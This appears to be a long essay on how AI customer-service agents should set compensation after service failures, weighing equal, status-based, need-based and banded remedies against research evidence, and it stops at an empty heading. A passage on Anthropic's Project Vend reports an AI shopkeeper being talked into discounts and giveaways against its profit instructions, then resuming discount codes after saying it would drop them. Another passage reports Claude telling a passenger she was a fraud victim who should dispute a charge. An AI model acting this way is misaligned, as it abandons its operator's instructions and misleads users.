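On Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* results page, the best agent has 83.1% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.77. An agent would get that consistency score if, for example, all five attempts ended the same way on 64% of the tasks and one attempt in five differed on the rest. More accurate agents were not always more consistent. One agent with 78.5% accuracy scored 0.50 for consistency, while another with 32.1% accuracy scored 0.69, largely because it failed the same tasks every time. Its answers may have varied more than that score suggests, because the measure records only success or failure and would count five wrong refunds of different sizes as perfectly consistent.

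Rabanser and colleagues also reworded the instructions for each task without changing their meaning. After rewording, the best agent on the results page kept 93% of its original success rate, and the others kept between 74% and 100%. So two customers with the same case may get different results because they word it differently. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, although the newest models broke the rules much less often. Later models may well do better.

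An agent might also give more to customers who complain more forcefully. Sierra praises GPT-5.5 for searching the bank's documents again for the right way to escalate a case when the customer grew frustrated, while weaker models carried on as before. This is sensible if the documents tell the agent to bring in a person. But the bank's documents also cover retention offers, and if frustration leads the agent to one of those, Ben gets more for his firm tone, just as he might from an employee. Researchers could test for this by changing only the customer's tone and keeping the case the same. τ-Trait, a variant described in *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026), makes simulated customers impatient, but it tests whether agents stay reliable, not whether impatient customers receive more.

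Employees are inconsistent too, and an AI agent that varies a little may still treat customers more equally than a call centre does. To compare them fairly, researchers would have to give employees the same cases several times.

If the remedy is a flat $75, the airline can avoid most of the problem by having ordinary software read the cancellation from the operations record and make the payment. A language model could answer passengers' questions about the payment without any power to change it. This protects equality only to the extent that the record is correct, since a wrong entry for the cause of the cancellation would affect everyone booked on the flight. But because the mistake would be the same for all of them, it would be easier to notice and correct.

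### A uniform rule that favours status

Even perfect consistency would not guarantee equal remedies. The compensation clause in τ-bench's airline policy, for example, reserves the $100 certificate for passengers who ask for it and have status, insurance or a business-class seat.

An agent that applied this clause correctly every time would give Ben $100 when he asked. A regular member who flew economy without insurance and asked just as firmly about the same cancellation would get nothing, as would a gold member who didn't ask. The agent would earn a perfect score for repeated success, because τ-bench checks whether it follows the policy and doesn't evaluate the policy itself. It would consistently base compensation partly on status and on asking, which supporters of equal remedies want to exclude.

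The clause is also easy to get wrong. Researchers who audited the 50 original airline tasks found errors in 24, including answer keys that contradicted the policy. According to Princeton, some keys required certificates for customers who did not meet the conditions, so an agent that correctly refused them would have failed the task.

To get equal remedies, the airline has to change the rule as well as automate it. A clause that pays $75 to every passenger on a cancelled flight would be shorter than the one in τ-bench and would leave an agent much less to interpret.

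### Losses that differ

The main objection is that a fixed rule gives the same remedy for different losses. Ana and Chloe were on the same cancelled flight, but Chloe lost four hours and Ana missed a funeral. Paying them both $75 looks equal only if the cancellation is all that counts, because the money makes up for far more of Chloe's loss than of Ana's. The principle that like cases deserve like treatment also implies that unlike cases may deserve different treatment, which the flat payment ignores.

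Customers seem to share this view. In Kenesei and Kolos's taxi experiment, participants expected much more back from a driver at fault if the delay made the passenger miss a flight.

Supporters can reply that the rule's categories were too coarse and should be refined. The airline could pay $75 for a cancellation, $150 if the passenger arrives more than eight hours late and $250 if she also misses a connection (all invented figures). Everyone in the same category would still get the same amount, and software could still apply the rule to every passenger. The remedy would then vary with the passenger's loss but not with her status or persistence.

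This answers much of the objection, but every new category adds a boundary. A passenger who arrives seven hours and 55 minutes late gets half as much as one who arrives ten minutes later. More categories make the steps smaller, but they make the table longer and harder for customers to check. The airline also cannot list every kind of loss in advance. It could leave some room for judgment within each category, but passengers in the same category might then get different amounts.

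The harder problem is getting the information. The airline's records show late arrivals and missed connections, so it can pay for those without being asked. But even if the table had a row for missed funerals, Ana would get the larger payment only if she wrote in. Someone else who missed a funeral but, like Chloe, didn't write in would get $75.

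## The case for larger remedies for more valuable customers

An airline that ranked its customers would give Ben more than Ana or Chloe, and people defend this on two grounds. The first is that he deserves more. He has spent far more with the airline than they have, so under the equity rule that Deutsch described, he should get more back when it lets him down. The second is that a discretionary remedy is money spent to keep a customer, so the airline can spend it, like advertising money, where it earns the most.

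The two arguments usually favour the same people, but they rest on different facts. What Ben deserves depends on what he has already spent, while the profit from keeping him depends on what he will spend in future and whether a payment would persuade him to stay.

### The most profitable payment

A company that can choose any amount needs to know how the chance of keeping a customer changes with the payment. The first dollars probably do the most, since loyalty levelled off as payments grew in the experiments by Haesevoets and colleagues. Suppose a payment of *c* dollars raises the chance that a customer stays by

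*a*(1 − e^(−*c*/*k*)).

Here *a* is the largest increase that any payment could achieve, and *k* sets how quickly the effect levels off. A payment of *k* dollars achieves 63% of the maximum, and three times as much achieves 95%. If the customer is worth *V* in future profit, the company's expected gain is

*aV*(1 − e^(−*c*/*k*)) − *c*.

It should keep raising the payment as long as one more dollar brings in more than a dollar. At a payment of *c*, the next dollar brings in (*aV*/*k*)e^(−*c*/*k*). Setting this equal to 1 and solving for *c* gives the best payment:

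*c* = *k* · ln(*aV*/*k*).

If *aV* is no larger than *k*, even the first dollar fails to earn itself back, so the best payment is nothing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 0.2 and *k* is $50. Ben is worth $2,000 to the airline, so his best payment is $50 × ln 8, or about $104. It raises the chance that he stays by 17.5 percentage points, which is worth $350, for a net gain of $246. Ana and Chloe are worth $200 each. The first dollar paid to either of them brings in 80 cents, so they get nothing, as does anyone worth $250 or less.

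Ana's missed funeral would barely change this. Even if it meant the right payment could raise her chance of staying by up to 50 percentage points, the formula would give her only $35.

The results also fit poorly with the argument that Ben deserves more. Above the cut-off, each doubling of customer value adds $35, so a customer worth ten times as much as Ben gets about $219, roughly twice his payment. A passenger about to retire after twenty years of flying with the airline may get nothing, because she will spend little more with it. Loyalty can also lower the payment. If Ben's status ties him to the airline so firmly that no payment could raise his chance of staying by more than two percentage points, *aV* falls to $40 and he gets nothing either. An airline that wants to reward loyalty therefore needs a different formula, and it will give up some profit by using one.

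The calculation also leaves out the effect on other customers. Suppose 100 passengers, each worth $200 to the airline, hear about Ben's $104. If each becomes 1.2 percentage points less likely to return, the airline loses about $240, nearly all of what it gained by paying Ben. So the business case depends partly on what other customers find out and how much they mind.

### Whether ranking customers pays

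*Customer Prioritization* (Homburg, Droll and Totzek, 2008) studied 310 companies, some selling to consumers and others to businesses. *When Social Media Delivers Customer Service* (Gunarathne, Rui and Seidmann, 2018) summarises the results. Companies that prioritised their best customers earned more per customer on average and had a higher return on sales. Prioritising improved relationships with top customers and did not affect relationships with those at the bottom.

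This supports ranking customers, but it concerns prioritisation in general and may not hold for remedies after a failure. Customers in the bottom tier may not notice that other people's calls are answered sooner, whereas passengers stuck at the same gate can compare their compensation emails. Companies also chose how much to prioritise, so the result may reflect better-run companies doing more of it.

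People who do notice unequal treatment tend to object. In two studies, Xia and Kukar-Kinney (2014), in *For our valued customers only*, found that favoured customers felt grateful and were more inclined to buy, while those treated worse had fairness concerns that turned them against the company. In a 2014 experiment by Söderlund and colleagues, which Gunarathne and colleagues also summarise, customers who received preferential treatment considered it just as unfair as customers who did not receive it, yet they were more satisfied. A company that looks only at its best customers' satisfaction scores could therefore conclude that they approve of a practice they consider unfair.

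Being favoured can be uncomfortable too. *Consumer Reaction to Unearned Preferential Treatment* (Jiang, Hoegg and Dahl, 2013) reports four experiments on unearned perks, such as surprise discounts and free upgrades. Recipients liked the perks but worried about being judged when other customers were watching. According to *When perks don't work* (2013), a university release about the research, shoppers who got free samples for no stated reason spent less time browsing at the booth. The researchers advise companies to give unearned perks in private. *Free perks and upgrades* (2013), a release from the journal's publisher, adds that customers should earn any special treatment they receive in public, and that all customers should understand the reason for it.

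Ben has earned his status, so this research gives the airline some support for treating him better openly. But people are not always comfortable with benefits they have earned. QUT's *Thank You, But No Thank You* describes studies in which people reacted badly to preferential treatment that seemed to harm someone else. Those who had earned it through loyalty felt ashamed, while those who had not were mainly embarrassed. A voucher for Ben takes nothing visible from Chloe, but giving him the last hotel room on the night of a cancellation would visibly leave her without one. Ben might prefer that the airline give the room to a family with small children.

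### When loyal customers feel betrayed

Loyal customers may react worst to unfair treatment, which is another reason to take special care of them. Grégoire and Fisher (2008), in *Customer betrayal and retaliation*, tested this with airline customers who had experienced a failure and then a poor recovery. The stronger the customer's relationship with the company, the more an unfair response felt like a betrayal. That sense of betrayal drove customers to retaliate, even when they had nothing to gain.

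Grégoire, Tripp and Legoux followed people who had complained online, and described this work in *When Customer Love Turns into Lasting Hate* (2009) and a later article for managers, *When Your Best Customers Become Your Worst Enemies* (2014). Over time, the complainants wanted revenge less but wanted to avoid the company more. Among those who had strong relationships with the company, the desire for revenge faded more slowly and the desire to avoid the company grew faster. These customers were also more receptive to an apology and compensation after they complained.

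These results support answering Ben promptly and well, but they give much weaker support for paying him more. Customers with strong ties were more receptive to *any* level of recovery, which suggests that a modest gesture might be enough. The 2016 study by Gelbrich and colleagues is better evidence for a larger sum, because it found that extra money kept its effect for longer among these customers.

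*Double jeopardy*, a study of online complaints, found that customers with strong ties to a company started out more forgiving than others but became more vengeful once it had failed them several times. By then, an accommodating reply increased their desire for revenge. An airline that has already cancelled three of Ben's flights may not be able to win him back with $104 and a friendly email.

Silvestro, Harris and Istanbulluoglu (2025), in *Managing novice and experienced customers*, tested overcompensation directly by asking 209 people to imagine that a hotel kept them waiting for a room they had booked, then failed in its first attempt to fix the problem. A manager then apologised and offered a $71 voucher. Some participants also got a $63 voucher, and others got only the $71 voucher but with a more empathetic apology.

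The extra $63 reduced the desire for revenge only among people who had bought about 24 or more hotel trips in the past five years, and it did not reduce anger. The more empathetic apology, which costs a hotel almost nothing, lowered anger by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, with no clear difference between novices and experienced travellers.

In 20 interviews that Silvestro and colleagues did beforehand, people who stayed in hotels once or twice a year valued almost any effort to make amends, while those who stayed six or more times a year saw an apology as only the start. This seems to favour paying Ben more, but the researchers measured experience with hotels in general. Someone who spends fifty nights a year with a competitor would count as highly experienced but be worth little to the hotel that let her down. The average desire for revenge was also only 2.3 out of 7, so there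 was little for the extra voucher to reduce.

### Customers with large followings

A customer may also be valuable because of the people she can reach. Gunarathne and colleagues studied 173,662 complaints that passengers tweeted at seven US airlines between September 2014 and May 2015. The airlines answered 46% of them, with rates from 36% at Southwest to 57% at American. Complainants with more followers were more likely to get an answer.

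The researchers controlled for what people complained about, how they wrote and how busy the airline was. Their logistic estimates imply that a passenger with 10,000 followers had about 50% higher odds of getting a reply than a similar passenger with 100. If 46% of passengers with 100 followers got a reply, about 56% of those with 10,000 would get one. Replies also came sooner for people with more followers, but only among the quarter of complainants with more than 608.

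This was before companies used AI agents for the job, and the study cannot show whether the airlines had a policy or their staff just paid more attention to popular users. Some companies did build influence into their systems. Klout scored people's online influence from 1 to 100, and Genesys added those scores to its call-centre software so that Genesys's clients could direct influential customers to specialised staff. American Airlines and Cathay Pacific once let people with high Klout scores into their lounges.

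Gunarathne and colleagues argue that favouring influential customers breaks all three of Deutsch's rules. The practice is neither equal nor based on need. It also fails on equity, because having followers is different from contributing to the airline, and their survey of complainants found no evidence that people with more followers spent more with it.

The profit argument, by contrast, supports paying more to customers with large audiences. An angry post that reaches a million people could drive away many of the airline's customers, so the airline could add that expected loss to *V* and pay the person who wrote it more. Anyone who defends value-based remedies only because they make money has no obvious reason to count only Ben's own ticket purchases. Those who think Ben has earned a larger remedy can object that an influencer on her first flight has earned nothing.

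Favouring the loudest customers also has a drawback that a company can miss. Research by Gu and Ye, cited by Gunarathne and colleagues, found that public replies made the complainants who received them more satisfied later, but made those who saw others get a reply and got none themselves less satisfied. An executive at Air France-KLM said its audience was suspicious of special treatment for famous people and that such a policy would backfire. Twitter's guide for companies advised them to ask whether their criteria would embarrass them if made public.

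### Scores that customers cannot see

Retailers already use scores to approve, delay or refuse refunds. Most of these scores estimate the risk that a claim is dishonest, not how much the customer is worth. People on every side of the debate can agree that a company need not pay a fraudster. But the two kinds of score get mixed up in practice because sellers of the software promise both to stop abuse and to please the best customers.

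Riskified, which sells fraud-detection software, offers Dynamic Returns, which lets a shop refund trusted customers at once, send them a replacement before the return arrives, or restrict the options of customers it considers risky. Ynetnews' *Retailers' tight return controls are hurting good shoppers, AI can fix it* reports Riskified's account of one retailer that instantly approved more than half of the returns from loyal customers. Satisfaction rose by more than 20% among those who received early refunds, but the figures don't cover customers who had to wait.

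Mastercard launched a similar service in April 2026. In *Returns can be risky business*, an article for the company, Sieger (2026) explains that the service's AI looks for patterns linked to reported fraud in anonymised card transactions, refunds and disputes. It gives the shop a score while the customer is making the return. The AI could flag dozens of returns to different sellers on one card, or frequent returns of expensive items. A customer's behaviour at one shop can therefore affect how another shop treats her.

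Even a good fraud score will flag many honest people. Mastercard estimates that about $17 billion of the $125 billion in returns it processed in 2024 was fraudulent, or 13.6%. Suppose a score caught 80% of the fraudulent money and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest (both rates are invented). About 44% of the flagged money would then belong to honest customers. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the shop does after a return is flagged. Mastercard suggests a shop might take a day or two to investigate, which does much less harm than refusing the return outright.

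The most detailed public description of a hidden score comes from a lawsuit. In *Shadi Hayden v. The Retail Equation, Inc. et al* (2022), shoppers sued a company that supplied risk scores to retailers including Sephora, Home Depot and Gap. They alleged that the scores drew on their purchases and returns, details from their identity documents, and data about people thought to be connected with them, and that the company considered which other customers were in the shop at the time. The shoppers said they had no chance to review or correct their scores and did not know what score they needed. *Hannum et al v. The Retail Equation, Inc. et al* (2021), a related complaint, alleged that the scores falsely labelled many people as fraudsters.

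The court had not yet tested these allegations when it ruled in May 2022. It dismissed the claims under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on which the shoppers based their demands for disclosure and correction. The Act covers reports used to decide whether someone is eligible for credit, insurance or a job, or for certain other purposes. The court reasoned that a shop considering a return isn't lending the customer money, because the customer has already paid. It let the privacy claim go ahead, partly because only the companies knew the extent of the scoring.

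Shoppers can now find out at least something about their records. In *Stores keep a file on your returns*, Komando (2026) tells readers how to see their report and warns that too many returns can get them banned.

Companies that judge customers by their complaint records can also end up treating them worse for being unlucky. The Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN 5035919* describes how the clothing retailer Next closed a British customer's account. Since 2016 Next had received £96 from her and settled £726 of claims for orders that she said had not arrived. Next also cited a return rate of 99.8%. She was an expensive customer, and a fraud score might well have flagged her. But if the parcels did go missing, each failure by Next or its courier made her look less valuable. Any airline that subtracts past compensation from customer value would similarly penalize passengers on its least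 reliable routes.

### Whether openness makes ranking fair

In October 2024, the online fashion retailer ASOS began charging customers with "frequently high return rates" £3.95 if they kept less than £40 worth of an order (Which?, *More than half of online fashion retailers don't offer free postal returns*). In June 2025 it closed some customers' accounts. ASOS told Retail Gazette that these belonged to a small group whose shopping had consistently broken its fair use policy (*Asos under fire after shutting customer accounts over returns rule*, 2025).

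Customers were angry and confused. *Saving costs or sacrificing loyal customers* (Burney, 2025) describes the complaints that spread on social media. One came from Rhea Sangha, a marketing manager who considered herself a loyal customer. BusinessCloud quotes her as saying that she spent hundreds of pounds a year with ASOS, including more than £350 in the previous month, and asking whether this was any way to treat its best customers. She judged her contribution by what she had bought, while ASOS was concerned with returns and their cost. Both could appeal to equity, but customers can't argue their side if they don't know what the company counts.

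ASOS's app now shows each customer a personal return rate. According to Which?, this is the value of what she returned over the past 12 months divided by the value of what she ordered. Above 70%, she pays return charges until her rate improves. She can check the rate, predict whether she will be charged and work to lower it. A fee is also much milder than a closed account, so if customers accept the new system more readily, it would be unclear how much of that is due to openness.

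If a company publishes its fraud threshold, a thief can stay just below it, so the company can reasonably keep some details of its fraud score secret. That reason doesn't justify hiding how much loyalty status adds to a goodwill payment.

Customers may well accept ranking in principle. Riskified commissioned a survey of 2,091 online shoppers in seven countries for *Rewriting the rules on returns*, and 56% preferred tailored or tiered return policies to the same policy for everyone, according to a company announcement published by Taiwan's Central News Agency (2026). But Riskified sells software for tailoring returns, and respondents may have pictured themselves in the better tier. People who support different return policies also may not support different remedies for the same failure.

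The advice from Jiang and colleagues' research likewise suggests that people will judge an earned benefit with a known reason more kindly than an unexplained one. This is indirect evidence for preferring open loyalty benefits to hidden scores, because neither the survey nor the perks experiments compared the two after a service failure. Openness mostly improves procedural justice, by letting customers check and correct the facts, and does less for distributive justice. If the airline published a rule giving Ben $150 and Chloe $75 for the same cancellation, Chloe would know why she got less but could still think that four lost hours were worth the same to both of them. Telling her that she could earn status too is a weak reply if she cannot afford to fly more. High customer value may also be correlated with income or race.

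The equity argument is strongest when the airline promises the extra compensation as part of its loyalty programme. Ben could then say that he chose this airline, and paid its fares, partly because of that promise. But if the promise is binding, the extra money is no longer discretionary, and the airline would still have to decide what to give all three passengers beyond what it owes them.

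## The case for fitting the remedy to individual circumstances

Some people would set each remedy according to how the failure affected the customer, and they would give Ana the most. Ben and Chloe each lost four hours because of the cancellation, while Ana missed a funeral. If the airline pays to make up for the harm it caused, it should pay more to the customers it harmed more.

Suppose the airline has $225 to divide, enough for three flat payments of $75. Ben and Chloe each lost $75 worth of time, and Ana lost $300 (all figures are invented). Flat payments would cover all of Ben's and Chloe's losses but only a quarter of Ana's. If the airline paid Ana $150 and the other two $37.50 each, everyone would recover half. Supporters of this view can therefore say that they also believe in equality, in the sense that everyone should recover the same share of their loss.

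Nobody can put a price on a missed funeral, but the argument needs only a rough ranking of losses. The argument also requires the airline to find out what each customer lost, and for this it draws on two of Leventhal's rules, accuracy and representativeness. The operations record is accurate about the delay but leaves out most of what Ana lost. If the airline never asks her, her concerns can't affect the decision. A fair decider therefore has to hear the customer's account before setting an amount.

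A customer's need can also differ from her loss. A passenger who arrives four hours late may lose a day's wages she needed for rent, while a rich passenger who misses a funeral has lost more but doesn't need $150. Deutsch's need rule would give more to the first passenger, whereas equal repair would give more to the second. Few companies would want to ask for bank statements, so they can respond to losses more easily than to poverty.

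Supporters of equal remedies can reply that the airline is paying for its poor performance, not for all the damage, since it did not choose the date of the funeral. In Kenesei and Kolos's taxi experiment, the amount participants expected depended on both blame and consequences, so they seemed to combine the two ideas.

### Whether software can hear a particular case

Many people doubt that AI can account for their unique characteristics and circumstances as well as a human can, a concern that Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) call uniqueness neglect in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*. In real and hypothetical choices about medical care, participants were less likely to use care from AI, would pay less for it, and were less sensitive to differences in providers' performance when one provider was automated.

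Further studies suggested that uniqueness neglect was the reason. Longoni and colleagues found stronger resistance among people who saw themselves as more unique. This resistance disappeared when the AI's care was described as personalised, when the patient was someone else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision. By the same logic, Ana might think a fixed table was good enough for Chloe but still want someone to listen to her own case.

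Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) clarified in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process*, a reply to critics, that people resist medical AI when all else is equal, but weigh that resistance against an option's other features. A passenger who distrusts software might therefore still prefer $150 from an AI agent today to $75 from an employee next month.

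These experiments came before AI agents that could hold a long conversation about a complaint. The belief is correct about a fixed table, which ignores everything outside its rows. But a language model can read about the funeral and respond to it.

People seem to have kept this belief as the technology changed. *Chatbots make even VIPs feel like "just another customer"*, from the Norwegian School of Economics, reports that even elite customers felt this way when they dealt with a chatbot. Describing the chatbot as personalised, premium or highly rated reduced the negative reaction by up to a third, whereas a personalised description had removed the resistance in the medical studies. However, Ana's case differs because she wants the company to recognise her loss, while elite customers want it to recognise their status.

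Familiarity with AI may not help much either. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people reacted worse to a language model than to a human in five economic games, and those who had used ChatGPT reacted just as badly. Researchers could test directly whether tailored remedies help by letting customers describe a hardship to an AI agent, having the agent adjust the remedy, and then asking the customers whether they still felt overlooked.

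### What agents do with a customer's story

An AI agent that can consider a customer's full story may still offer a remedy before hearing all of it. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) built 2,500 scenarios from real customer complaints on X about airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride and delivery services. A language model played the customer, who knew the whole story but revealed it gradually. The agent could offer up to $200 in goodwill compensation. The researchers recorded when the agent made its first offer and how much of the story it had heard by then.

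| Agent | Conversations with an offer in the agent's first two turns | Average share of the story heard before the first offer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79% | 26% |
| GPT-4o mini | 80% | 21% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 19% |

When agents had the full story from the start, they scored higher on all three kinds of justice and offered somewhat more money. The justice scores came from another language model and agreed well with human ratings, but none of the ratings came from anyone who had experienced the failure.

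Most agents offered more for more serious kinds of complaint. GPT-5's average offer rose from about $42 in the least severe group to about $60 in the most severe. However, Ng and colleagues graded severity by type of complaint, so the result doesn't show that an agent would pay Ana more than Chloe, who would make the same type of complaint about the same cancellation. Newer models may ask more questions before offering money.

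### Vulnerable customers

Hermann, Yalcin Williams and Puntoni hope that AI will detect needs that customers don't mention. They define vulnerable consumers as people who temporarily or permanently lack access to resources or control over them. Under their framework, AI would detect vulnerability, serve these customers better and give them more power. In an example from McCombs School of Business' *AI Can Boost Service for Vulnerable Customers*, the software detects that a customer seems overwhelmed and advises the employee to explain the options and their pros and cons in simple terms.

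This could help Ana if grief made it hard for her to explain what had happened. Some customers may also find it easier to tell software about money trouble than to tell an employee who might judge them. But the proposal is a framework and does not test a working system, and the example changes how the company explains things, not how much it pays.

Basing the amount on signs of distress would be riskier. The software may misread those signs, and a customer may not want an airline to guess that she is grieving. A company could also use the same signs to offer less to someone who seems too tired to argue. Williams argues that helping vulnerable customers often increases loyalty and profit. When it doesn't, perhaps because the passenger rarely flies, the company needs another reason to help.

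### Losses the airline can't verify

If an airline pays extra to every passenger who reports a serious loss, such as missing a funeral, most of that money can go to people who lied, even when the great majority of passengers are honest. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1,000 passengers have their flights cancelled and 20 of them miss something as serious as a funeral. If half of those 20 write in and 3% of the other 980 make up a similar loss, the airline receives 10 true claims and about 29 false ones. About three-quarters of the extra money then goes to false claims.

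Asking for proof would stop most of the false claims, but it would also give grieving people another task. If half of the ten honest claimants gave up, only five of the 20 passengers with serious losses would get the larger remedy. The airline has to choose between paying more false claims and deterring some honest ones, and the choice should depend on the amount. It could reasonably take a passenger's word for an extra $40 and ask for a document before paying $400.

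### An advantage for those who plead well

Even when every claim is true, a remedy that depends on the customer's story may favour people who tell it well, or who simply ask. *Project Vend*, published by Anthropic in June 2025, describes a small shop that the company's AI model Claude ran in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude's instructions were to make a profit, but employees talked it into numerous discount codes, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. After one employee questioned having a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, Claude announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

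Anthropic's *Project Vend* update (December 2025) describes a second phase, in which the company used newer models and added a second AI agent to manage the AI shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them act like a friend who wants to be nice.

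The shop's customers were unusual, since many were Anthropic employees who enjoyed testing the model. Many of the concessions also had nothing to do with service failures. Still, an employee who paid the marked price got a worse deal than a colleague who pushed for a discount. The rise in refunds also suggests that when a company caps one kind of concession, an agent may become more generous with another.

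More controlled tests have had mixed results on how much a customer's manner matters. When Ng and colleagues varied customers' manner, agents tended to wait for passive customers to take the lead but could give in too easily to highly aggressive ones. This pattern would be bad for Chloe even if she did get in touch.

Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026), in *DRIP-R*, gave four models 40 return requests that Amazon's policy leaves open to interpretation. Ten invented customers made each request. Extraverted and neurotic customers got slightly better results relative to the company's interests, and agreeable ones slightly worse, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.11 in size. The ten customers also differed in age, income and way of speaking, so personality may not have been the cause. All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of cases, so much of the variation had nothing to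 do with the customer.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested whether writing style alone affects the remedy. Two language models rewrote 1,000 real complaints about US financial companies in 36 styles, with instructions to keep every fact. Three AI systems then decided whether each complaint deserved money, some other action or nothing. On average, the share of complaints awarded money differed by less than half a percentage point between any two groups of styles. But two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6–6.3% of the time, depending on the system.

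Style gave writers little predictable advantage, and its effect on any single complaint was closer to random. The styles reflected age, education, social status and where people live. Their effects on particular groups raise a separate question of discrimination. Priest did not test grief, anger or persistence, and customers could not reply to a refusal.

People can also gain by knowing what to ask for. In *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services*, which Public Citizen summarises, Haendler and Heimer analysed nearly two million complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. Customers with higher incomes and more education were more likely to request a refund explicitly, claim fraud and send supporting documents, and companies responded better to them. When the regulator reviewed companies' responses, customers got more money back overall, but those with higher incomes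 and more education gained disproportionately.

### When AI writes the complaint

AI could reduce this advantage by helping people who struggle to make their case. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models in US consumer financial complaints*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) ran detection software on 1.13 million complaints to the same regulator. By March 2024, 9.8% appeared to be written by AI. After ChatGPT came out, companies gave some form of relief, not always money, for 49.3% of the complaints that appeared to be AI-written and 39.9% of those that appeared to be human-written.

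People who use AI may differ from people who don't. To allow for this, the researchers predicted AI use from local internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. They estimated that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points. The estimate assumes that these local conditions affect relief only through AI use. Neither condition predicted who got relief before ChatGPT, which supports the assumption.

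Shin and colleagues ran three experiments in which a total of 1,010 people imagined handling complaints and rated how likely they were to offer compensation. Ratings were 0.17 to 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale when ChatGPT had edited a complaint to make it clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts. The researchers also found that customers who used AI would otherwise have been less likely to get relief, and they call the technology an equaliser. However, fewer than a tenth of complaints used AI at the time, so the benefit may shrink as polished complaints become normal.

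In *Using AI to write complaint letters?*, the travel ombudsman Michelle Couch-Friedman (2026) describes AI-written letters that read like aggressive legal briefs, cite laws that don't exist and demand highly inflated compensation. Companies often ignore these letters, and some customers risk being blacklisted. One cruise passenger who regretted buying a $25,000 ring asked Claude about it and was told that she was a victim of fraud and should dispute the card payment, although she had bought the ring willingly and still had it.

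These accounts are compatible because the AI in Shin and colleagues' experiments improved complaints without changing the facts, while the AI in Couch-Friedman's examples invents legal claims or encourages weak ones. She also hears mainly from travellers whose complaints have gone badly, so her cases can't show how often AI helps. Ana could benefit from a clear letter about the funeral, but she could lose the sympathy she deserves if she bases her demand on a law that doesn't exist.

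*AI could rebalance power between people and the services they use* (Stafford, 2026) reports research on personal AI agents that would deal with companies for people who feel overwhelmed or excluded. Such an agent could eventually pursue Chloe's claim without her having to complain. But if only some passengers had a capable agent, the advantage would shift from those who argue well to those with better software.

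### A short list of checkable facts

Supporters can answer many of these objections by limiting the circumstances that count. An airline might pay more for an unplanned night away, a cancelled medical appointment or a missed funeral. It could send every passenger the same short form and ask for one document. Chloe would then have the same chance as Ben to report a loss, and passengers would not get more money for telling a more moving story.

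AI systems respond strongly to facts. Priest had a language model edit complaints so that they either described a documented bank error with a financial loss or made the problem the customer's own fault. Across the three systems, the difference between these versions was 49 to 387 times as large as the largest gap between groups of writing styles. But the systems saw only the text and could not check whether the document existed. If a company uses a list of accepted hardships, it therefore needs to verify claims, or people will mainly use the list to learn what to lie about.

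Clear instructions help agents too. When Borkakoty and colleagues replaced each ambiguity in the returns policy with a fixed rule, agents' adherence to the policy rose by 0.26 points on a five-point scale. In Ng and colleagues' tests, written procedures raised GPT-5's average justice score from 3.45 to 3.92 out of 5, while its average goodwill offer fell slightly. Adding example cases to the procedures removed most of the gain, perhaps because the model did not reconcile the two well. Anthropic likewise found that making its AI shopkeeper follow procedures was one of the most effective changes.

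The list loses part of what made the argument from need attractive. A passenger who missed her last chance to see a dying friend may have lost as much as Ana, but she has no funeral notice to send and her loss may not be on the list. Requiring documents also favours people who keep them, and Haendler and Heimer's results suggest that these customers tend to have more money and education. The airline could let an employee consider losses that the list leaves out, but those passengers would again have to persuade someone, and the ones who plead well would regain some of their advantage.

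## The case for published bands with limited room for judgment

A company can apply a uniform rule and still account for individual losses by publishing a few compensation bands, each with a minimum and a maximum. It sorts cases into bands by how seriously the failure affected the customer. The employee or AI agent deciding the case can adjust the amount within a band only for reasons the company has stated in advance, and someone else checks the exceptions. Passengers affected similarly by a disruption then get similar amounts, but a passenger who missed a funeral because of it can get much more.

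### Confining, structuring and checking discretion

The theory comes from public administration. In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), the law professor Kenneth Culp Davis asked how to reduce the injustice that officials cause when they decide cases as they see fit. Reiss (1970), reviewing the book for the *Michigan Law Review*, quotes his answer that governments should remove unnecessary discretion, then confine, structure and check the rest.

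- Confining: rules set the outer limits of what an official may decide.
- Structuring: openness about policies and reasons guides how the official chooses within those limits.
- Checking: supervisors and reviewers look at the decision and can correct it.

For a goodwill payment, the upper and lower limits of each band confine the decision, a published list of reasons structures it, and a second person's approval checks it. Davis wanted the optimum amount of control for each discretionary power, which may be well below the maximum. Reiss objected that Davis never explained how to find the optimum and gave no before-and-after evidence that such controls reduce injustice.

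Davis also relied heavily on officials' goodwill. In *Foreword*, an introduction to a set of papers on Davis's ideas, Havighurst (1972) doubted that officials put the public's interests ahead of their own any more than other people do. The problem is worse for an airline, which saves money whenever it pays less. A published band makes payments more predictable but doesn't ensure that they are adequate, since the airline could set the band at $5 to $10 and apply it perfectly.

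Research on juries gives another reason for using bands. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, asked people eligible for jury service about punitive damages in personal injury cases. Participants largely agreed on how outrageous a company's conduct was, but the sums they awarded were much more erratic. In Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade's *Assessing Punitive Damages* (1997), judgments were fairly uniform on a scale from 0 to 6 but unpredictable in dollars. Punishing a company differs from compensating a customer for inconvenience, but the results suggest asking the decider to rate how serious a case is and using a table to convert that rating into an amount.

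### The Financial Ombudsman Service's bands

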